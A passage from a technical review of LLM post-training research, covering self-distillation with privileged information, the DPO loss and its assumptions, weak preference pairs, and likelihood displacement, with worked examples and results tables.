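Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, examined that last case in more detail. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six versions of the privileged information, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens). A Qwen3-1.7B student trained with thinking off and took the test with thinking on. Its accuracy rose by these amounts:

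| What the teacher saw | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer only | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The complete trace | 2.38 |

More than half of the best gain remained without any privileged information. The polished solution's extra 1.3 points were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six versions. Revealing more of the solution did not reliably help, and the complete trace gave the smallest gain of any version on outside benchmarks.

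A third set of controls, in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The average score of the three Qwen3 models rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the solution in the teacher's prompt and to 55.4% without it. Li, Xue and colleagues also tried answer-only prompts and unrelated problems with their solutions, and concluded that the whole teacher prompt shapes the signal, not only the meaning of the solution. Qiu and Agarwal summarise work by two other groups, Ichihara and colleagues and Shrestha and Tessier, who found that students can improve about as much, and on some benchmarks more, when the teacher's prompt contains the solution to a different problem.

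These results also affect how to interpret the original claims. According to Zhang, Chow and colleagues, the original experiments paired a teacher in thinking mode with a student that responded directly. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning and GRPO, but neither comparison would show whether a gain came from the difference in modes.

### Where the results depend on the model

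The control experiments give the most consistent results for students that train with thinking on. If the teacher also has thinking on and sees no solution, it starts out identical to the student, so the KL divergence is zero and training changes nothing. Any effect must come from the privileged information or the instructions around it, and with the standard method it is usually harmful. Li and colleagues saw the Qwen3 average fall from 53.5% to 50.7%. In Qiu and Agarwal's runs, all three model sizes ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that switching to thinking-on attempts turned gains into losses for both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. The switch also made the attempts much longer, so thinking mode may not be the only cause.

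One proposed explanation is that a teacher given the answer doesn't need to write "wait" or "let me check", so the student learns to stop reconsidering. Zhang, Chow and colleagues confirmed that the teacher lowers the probability of such words, but their other results suggest that this explanation is at best incomplete. The teacher lowered the probability both for students that improved and for those that got worse, and relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often students used them.

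The SmolLM3 results are also the clearest evidence for showing the teacher a detailed solution. After 50 steps, students whose teacher saw the complete trace scored 2.0 points higher, when tested with thinking on, than those whose teacher saw nothing extra. But when the same step-50 students responded directly, those taught with the trace scored 10.6 points lower. By step 100, with thinking on, both groups had fallen below the starting model, though the group taught with the trace had lost less.

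It is less clear whether feedback works better than a solution. The audits mostly used worked solutions in mathematics, while SDPO's strongest results came from error messages in programming. Qiu and Agarwal describe an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that used feedback drawn from the student's own attempts. On competition mathematics, the teacher's token scores were almost useless for telling right from wrong, and training did worse than reinforcement learning on final answers. On biology questions, the scores separated right from wrong and students learned. An error message that names a line of code may locate a mistake in a way that a reference solution can't, but none of these experiments compared feedback with solutions on the same problems.

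### Acting on information the student does not have

A teacher that is right at every position can still set a target the student can't match. Suppose two tasks look alike without the teacher's hint, which points to a list of recommendations in one and a list of playlists in the other. If the teacher gives the right list a probability of 0.95 each time, the student gets closest to both targets by giving each list 0.5. The student can still fully copy the teacher's confident manner, because that is the same in both tasks.

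Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, observed something similar in agents, models that carry out tasks over several turns by running code. With an instruction in its prompt, one model fetched a user's recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. After self-distillation, and without the instruction, it still took two turns, but it queried the playlists, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, distilled agents scored below the untrained model. Errors do more harm here than in a written solution, because each one changes the state in which the agent takes its next step.

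Su and colleagues' alternative, privileged self-practice, uses the hint only to produce better attempts. When most attempts at a task fail, another language model writes a short instruction as the hint, and the agent tries again. As in SAGE, the instruction stays in the prompt while GRPO trains on the resulting attempts. In 78% of successful guided attempts at tasks the starting model couldn't solve, the instruction strongly influenced only one turn. The reward also reinforces the other turns, which the agent could take unaided.

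Across two benchmarks and three models, self-practice produced average scores 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than GRPO alone. GRPO alone had no access to the instructions, so part of that advantage may come from the model that wrote them. The comparison with self-distillation is more informative because both methods use privileged information, and only self-practice consistently beat GRPO.

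### Variants that did better

Purified OPSD, which Qiu and Agarwal tested but did not invent, has the best support of the variants in the audits. It discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution regardless of the problem, and keeps the target close to the starting model's probabilities. With thinking on for both teacher and student, it finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model at all three sizes of Qwen3, while the standard method lost accuracy. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model from another family, it reached 58.5%, compared with 55.8% before training and 52.4% with the unmodified teacher. Both training runs used the same uncapped loss, so the difference between them came from the target. Purified OPSD also scored higher than the standard method on two programming benchmarks.

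The gains are small, but a teacher without privileged information would have produced no update in this setting. They are therefore the best evidence so far that giving the teacher a solution can improve how the student performs without one.

Other variants change what the teacher sees. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the full solution with an outline of the problem-solving steps, and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) compares full solutions with bare answers and several levels of abstraction. Both report that less detailed guidance can work better than a complete solution, which is consistent with the complete trace's poor results on outside benchmarks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the informed and uninformed versions together on the informed version's attempts. It rewards the informed version for success while keeping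 it close to the uninformed version, so that it doesn't drift towards solutions the uninformed version can't follow.

Shorter training signals sometimes help. Li and colleagues got better results from scoring the first 256 tokens of an attempt than the last 256. With thinking on, they found small gains only for some models and only when attempts were short.

A developer who tries any of these methods should also train a second student as a control, in the same way but with a teacher that sees only the problem. If that teacher and the student share a prompt and a mode, the student gets no update, so the developer can give the teacher an unrelated solution instead. The developer should test both students with thinking on and off, over several random seeds, and well beyond the first few dozen steps, since a lead at step 20 had reversed by step 100.

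## Rejected responses in preference training

Preference training needs only two responses to the same prompt and a judgement that one is better, whereas self-distillation needs a worked solution or some other feedback to correct a failed attempt. The rejected response can help train a reward model, whose scores then train the policy, or it can enter the policy's own loss, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

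### Training through a reward model

A reward model gives each response a score s. Its loss on one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

The σ term is the probability the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the label. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest steps on pairs the reward model ranks incorrectly.

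The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average of

s(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The second term penalises the policy for making a response more likely than it is under the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because the policy could otherwise settle on a few high-scoring responses.

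In this approach, the policy never trains on the rejected response. Suppose a judge rejects a summary because it invents a quotation. The policy learns to avoid inventing quotations only if the reward model gives low scores to other summaries that do the same. Reinforcement learning does make some responses less likely, but these are new responses the policy has just written that score below average.

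### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the objective above in four steps.

1. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) sums the numerator over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e^(1/β) times what it was under the reference model. That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

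2. Z(x) is too expensive to compute, but rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

   r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels.

4. Putting the policy π in place of π* and using the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

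   loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) )

Here m is the margin. Each of its two terms is an implicit reward, β times the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. The developer needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training.

The gradient of the loss is

∇ loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

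Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. Both pushes have the same weight, σ(−m), which is close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected response and close to 0 when they strongly favour the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

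### A worked example

For one pair with β = 0.1, the policy and the reference model are identical before training, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training then changes the chosen response's log-probability by −2 and the rejected response's by −10, the margin becomes 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8. The loss falls to 0.371, even though the chosen response is now e^−2, or about 0.14, times as likely as it was. The table compares this with other outcomes.

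| Change for chosen | Change for rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| +4 | −4 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| −10 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.171 | 0.69 |

The second and third rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, but in the third row the chosen response has become about 55 times as likely. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability while the loss improves. The next section covers its causes and remedies.

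The policy can also be more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one even when the margin is positive. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one's. After the changes in the second row, the difference is still 12, so the policy is over 160,000 times as likely to write the rejected response.

### The assumptions behind DPO

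The derivation assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the disagreements and ties described earlier often violate. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO aims for without that assumption. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_c and π_r, the policy with the lowest loss is proportional to

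π_ref(y | x) · ( π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x) )^(1/β)

The change in a response's probability therefore depends on how much more often it appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If it appears twice as often, this formula multiplies its reference probability by 2 when β is 1 and by 1,024 when β is 0.1, before rescaling. A habit equally common in both groups has no effect, but one that is more common among the chosen responses for an irrelevant reason, such as their length, gets amplified.

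DPO also needs data that include good responses. Its loss has no term for a response that never appears in the data, so any increase in that response's probability is a side effect of training on others. Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that a training step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. That can't be exactly true of a language model, because responses share the same parameters and their probabilities must sum to one.

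The third assumption concerns the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the responses if it is available. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. Because the formula for π* multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response that the reference model almost never writes needs a very large reward to become common.

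### Evidence that the chosen response matters most

A developer who can sample many responses to each prompt has to decide which to pair. Pan and colleagues compared ways of doing this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and ranked them with a reward model. In one set of runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In another, they always used the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to user requests and a correction removes the advantage of longer responses. Before preference training, the model scored 12.7.

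| Quality of the response that varied | Best chosen, rejected varied | Worst rejected, chosen varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | – |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Best | – | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. However, a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so this comparison doesn't show which of them matters. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets that varied quality and gap separately, both measured by the reward model:

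| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With the same chosen responses, widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. With similar gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from widening the gap while keeping the quality of chosen responses constant, but these figures overstate the gap's effect because the chosen responses in those comparisons were not equally good.

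Pan and colleagues also studied a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. They show that, for small β, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the margin stays small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the gradient terms that lower the probability of the policy's own responses average out to almost zero, as a baseline term does in reinforcement learning.

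The experiment was consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for fine-tuning on the best responses alone. Ordinary DPO, with the worst responses as rejected examples, scored 36.5, only slightly more than fine-tuning. Its lead over fine-tuning was clearer on other tests. It scored 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, and 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Judging by AlpacaEval 2 alone would therefore understate how much the rejected responses contributed.

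### Evidence that weak pairs can be enough

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as one response is better than the other in a useful respect.

In the simplest experiment, a response counted as better if it had more bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

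| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings, as in its examples. DPO increased the number of headings far beyond that in both examples, until nearly every word was a heading. The pairs indicated that more headings were better but not when to stop, which would be a problem for any quality that is good only in moderation.

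Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training, starting from the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. The model's developers had built their preference data from the responses of large models, which GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge, taking every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one. The table shows averages over eleven benchmarks and, separately, AlpacaEval 2 scores.

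| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the original data. Its chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as the Tülu model on average but much better at some tasks. On the MATH benchmark, for example, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the Tülu model 31.2, so the Tülu model's rise to 42.6 after DPO doesn't show that weak examples were enough. The 1.5B model gives clearer evidence that weak examples can be enough. It scored 66.2 on GSM8K, below the Tülu model's 76.0, yet training on its responses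 raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8.

Model size was a good substitute for a judge in labelling the pairs. GPT-4o's choices matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

Geng and colleagues study logistic regression, a simple classifier, to explain how a weak pair can teach a stronger model. Two teachers label each example, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. With two possible labels, the student learns nothing when the teachers agree. Suppose one teacher is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The better teacher alone is right on 28% of examples and the worse one alone on 18%, so the preference favours the correct label in 61% of their disagreements, even if the student is already 80% accurate.

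The proof also requires that the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's existing ones. In high dimensions, this holds for most randomly chosen pairs of teachers. But language models trained on similar text are not like randomly chosen pairs, and may share many errors. The proof therefore makes the result plausible but doesn't show when it will hold.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose as the quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the Tülu model to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected responses were far better than the Tülu model's own, so training pushed it away from good behaviour.

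### Do the two findings conflict?

In both papers, a modest gap is enough and widening it further helps little. Their quality scales differ, so readers can't check whether Pan and colleagues' gaps were all past the point where Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off. Even the weakest data in Pan and colleagues' controlled comparison raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 21.3. This may be another case of delta learning, but Pan and colleagues don't report how the chosen responses in that data compared with the model's own responses before training.

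The two studies disagree about how much it helps to further improve chosen responses that are already better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that this added little to the average across eleven benchmarks. Pan and colleagues found large gains on AlpacaEval 2, but the same improvements added only 3.0 and 1.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the choice of benchmark.

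Higher-rated chosen responses don't always produce a better model, even on AlpacaEval 2, where their quality seems to matter most. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original Tülu 3 data at 4.44 out of 5 and those from Qwen 2.5 3B at 3.98, yet the Qwen data led to the higher AlpacaEval 2 score.

A developer with strong responses should focus on choosing good responses before deciding which ones to reject. Pan and colleagues cite work by Khaki and colleagues in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst one. A developer without strong responses can still pair weak ones, preferably choosing a response close to the model's own level and rejecting one that is clearly worse.

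The choice of rejected response may matter more when answers are either right or wrong. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that plausible wrong answers had more influence as negative examples than implausible ones. Training on correct answers alone did little to reduce the likelihood of the plausible wrong answers. In Pan and colleagues' data, by contrast, the rejected responses closest to the chosen ones gave the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score. This may be because the second-best reply to a user can still be good, whereas a plausible wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is still wrong.

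### Rejecting the policy's own responses

The responses in a preference dataset may be off-policy, meaning they did not come from the current version of the model being trained. Lowering the probability of a response the model would never write does little directly to improve what users see. Using the model's current outputs as the rejected responses targets its behaviour more directly, but requires new samples and new judgements.

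*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of on-policy sampling and the negative gradient separately. Of the two, DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, while repeatedly sampling from the policy and fine-tuning on its best responses has only on-policy sampling. Reinforcement learning methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) have both. The experiments ranged from small artificial problems to full language models trained on preference data.

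In general, methods with either feature did better than supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, and the two features had complementary benefits. Tajwar and colleagues found this surprising because the reward model that scored the new samples had learned from the same fixed preference data. The advantage was largest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning could work well when the reference model already produced those responses often.

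They explain this with the two directions of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning behaves like forward KL, so the policy has to spread probability over all the good responses. On-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses behave more like reverse KL, so the policy can quickly concentrate on a few good responses. This helps if one good response is enough, but it may reduce variety.

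Pan and colleagues later tested on-policy rejected responses directly. They replaced part of a fixed dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy:

| Average score of chosen responses | Share of on-policy data | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
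| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

A small share of on-policy data improved results on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K, mainly when the chosen responses were good. Doubling the share brought no further improvement, and TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points with the better dataset. Pan and colleagues didn't test shares above 20%, because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data could make training unstable.

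The weak-pair results also show that on-policy responses aren't essential. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, Qwen models wrote both responses in every pair, and the Tülu model's average still rose by 6.2 points. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with its own responses as chosen and the 3B version's as rejected, the average rose by only 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the starting model, but the second shows that using the policy's own text as the chosen response doesn't guarantee a large gain.

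### What the negative term adds

DPO combines an upward push on the chosen response with a downward push on the rejected one, so a better final score doesn't reveal what each contributed. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates them with a measurement called endpoint probing. The researchers train a model to the end and record its responses to held-out prompts. These responses are the endpoints. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and calculate

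score = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

L_end is the supervised loss on the endpoints, and L_part is either the upward or the downward part of the DPO loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a small step on L_part makes the final responses more likely. If the dot product is negative, the step makes them less likely.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. For Pythia, on prompts like those in the training data, the upward push accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final responses. The downward push had no clear effect of this kind.

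On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the upward push at first moved Pythia towards its final responses, while the downward push worked against this. Later in training, the two pushes switched roles. In Qwen, too, the downward push had a sustained effect towards the final responses only in the later phase. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why DPO can generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

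A push with a negative score isn't necessarily harmful, because the model's final responses may not be the best it could write. To test whether these pushes were harmful, the researchers removed the downward push early in training and, in a separate run, the upward push late in training. Both changes lowered the win rate. They conclude that each push usefully restrains the other when the other dominates.

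They also designed a schedule that gives more weight to the upward push at first, then gradually shifts weight to the downward push. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate for three models, averaged over three runs each. The result is hard to reconcile with the removal experiment, where removing the downward push early lowered the win rate, because the schedule also starts by reducing that push. The two experiments suggest that the balance between the pushes matters at each stage of training, but they don't establish what it should be.

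The pattern was different in PPO and GRPO, where the policy trained on its own new responses. There, the downward push worked against the final responses throughout. The researchers interpret this as keeping the policy exploring alternatives, though the measurement can't show whether those alternatives were better.

### One task, three uses of a failed attempt

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, used a single task to compare discarding wrong outputs, rationalising them, and training on them as rejected responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two responses is better, writing its reasoning before its verdict. The labels in UltraFeedback served as the correct verdicts.

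In one case, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge prefers the second because it gives more detail, although the user asked for only two animals. A developer can use such a mistaken verdict in three ways:

- Discard it, as in STaR without rationalisation, and fine-tune the judge on its successful attempts.
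- Have a model rationalise the correct verdict, and fine-tune the judge on the result.
- Use the mistaken reasoning and verdict as the rejected response in DPO, with reasoning that reached the correct verdict as the chosen one.

The table gives accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons and on RewardBench, a separate test of judges. Each score uses a majority vote over 32 samples.

| Treatment of mistaken verdicts | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
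|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
| Discarded | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Rationalised | About the same as rejected | Below the untrained judge |
| Rejected | 73.9% | 81.9% |

(The paper gives two figures for the untrained judge on RewardBench.)

Discarding the mistakes did not improve performance on the training task, possibly because lucky guesses were kept. Lucky guesses also passed STaR's filter on yes-or-no questions. If the untrained judge guessed whenever it couldn't work out a verdict, nearly half of its correct verdicts were guesses.

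Using the mistakes as rejected responses improved accuracy on both tests. It also raised a judge's accuracy on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, from 68.8% to 90.2%. The same judge's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions but fell from 78.0% to 75.0% on the benchmark's other questions.

Rationalisation matched DPO on both training datasets, but the judge it produced did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. The two methods were not evaluated on quite equal terms. The loss for the rationalised version covers every labelled comparison, so the new explanations may have replaced the judge's reasoning where it was right as well as where it was wrong.

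Mahan and colleagues suggest that the judge generalised poorly because the rationalised explanations were off-policy, meaning unlike the reasoning the judge would write itself. Another experiment gives this some support. When they fine-tuned the judge only on GPT-4's reasoning, it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of reasoning and the judge then trained on its own, the scores reached 71.7% and 78.3% by the third round.

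But the same procedure failed when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the first round instead. The judge's RewardBench score then fell from 77.1% to 63.4% as it continued training on its own reasoning. Off-policy text can't be the whole explanation, and Mahan and colleagues did not test whether seeing the correct verdict had itself weakened the rationalised reasoning.

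## When pushing down a rejected response also lowers the good one

In likelihood displacement, the chosen response becomes less likely even as the DPO loss falls. Its lost probability has to go to other responses, and the harm depends on which ones gain it.

### One update on four tokens

Suppose a model has four possible next tokens. It gives each token v a raw score, the logit z_v, and turns the logits into probabilities by dividing e^(z_v) by the sum of these terms over all four tokens. A gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of token k changes the logits as follows:

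change in z_k = p_k − 1

change in z_v = p_v, for every other token v

Each of the other logits rises by its token's current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains most. The table shows one step that pushes down token 1, first when that token is likely and then when it is unlikely.

| | Token 1 (penalised) | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely wrong token, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
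| Change in logit | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| After | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Unlikely wrong token, before | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Change in logit | −0.98 | +0.80 | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| After | 0.004 | 0.893 | 0.087 | 0.016 |

When the penalised token is likely, the probabilities of the other three all rise. When it is unlikely, it has almost no probability to lose, yet token 2 still gains 0.093, most of which comes from tokens 3 and 4. Token 3 loses over 40% of its probability, even if it is the right answer.

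Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which draws on *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, his paper with Danica Sutherland. The effect is strongest when the model assigns one output a much higher probability than the others and training penalises an output it would very rarely produce, as often happens with off-policy rejected responses.

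DPO reduces its push on a pair as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens too slowly to prevent squeezing. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 20 before the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12. By then the rejected response may be too unlikely to matter, but training still pushes it down.

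### Why the upward push may not compensate

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Suppose token 3 is the chosen response in the second case, and the model can set each logit independently. If both pushes have size 1, they cancel on every token except the chosen and rejected ones. Token 3's logit then rises by 1 and token 1's falls by 1, which raises token 3's probability from 0.15 to 0.33. So squeezing alone can't explain displacement here. Displacement also depends on the logits sharing parameters, as they do in a real model.

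Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

g_c · g_c − g_c · g_r

The chosen response's probability falls if g_c · g_r is larger than g_c · g_c, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed g_c · g_r for held-out UltraFeedback pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and found that it was positive for 71.4% of them. In those pairs, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one, though not always enough to outweigh the upward push.

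Pushing down a rejected answer can lower the preferred one even when both are single tokens, because of how a model's last layer computes logits. Each logit is the dot product of a vector belonging to the token and a hidden embedding, which represents the text so far. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = +1. The logit of "Yes" therefore rises by 1, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" by 2. If the three probabilities start at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but it is also over four times as likely to answer "Yes" as before.

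### Experiments with one-token answers

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found the same thing in real models. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training pairs or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. To test whether displacement required any of these, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives averages over ten prompts, including the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training.

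| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
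| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred token's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and they call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses. Catastrophic displacement happened mainly when the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning. Models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

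For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_r the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c

This score is the earlier expression with hidden embeddings in place of full gradients and the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1.

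Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the ranking. Pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, and the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Two other measures of similarity, including one based on how many edits would turn one response into the other, did not predict the drops in probability.

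Some of this success may come from length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a 10-token chosen response and a 20-token rejected one would score 200 − 100 = 100. Swapping the lengths would give 200 − 400 = −200. In real models, nearly all the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive, and the high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, so the test doesn't fully separate similarity from length. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version of the score when they filtered data.

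### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

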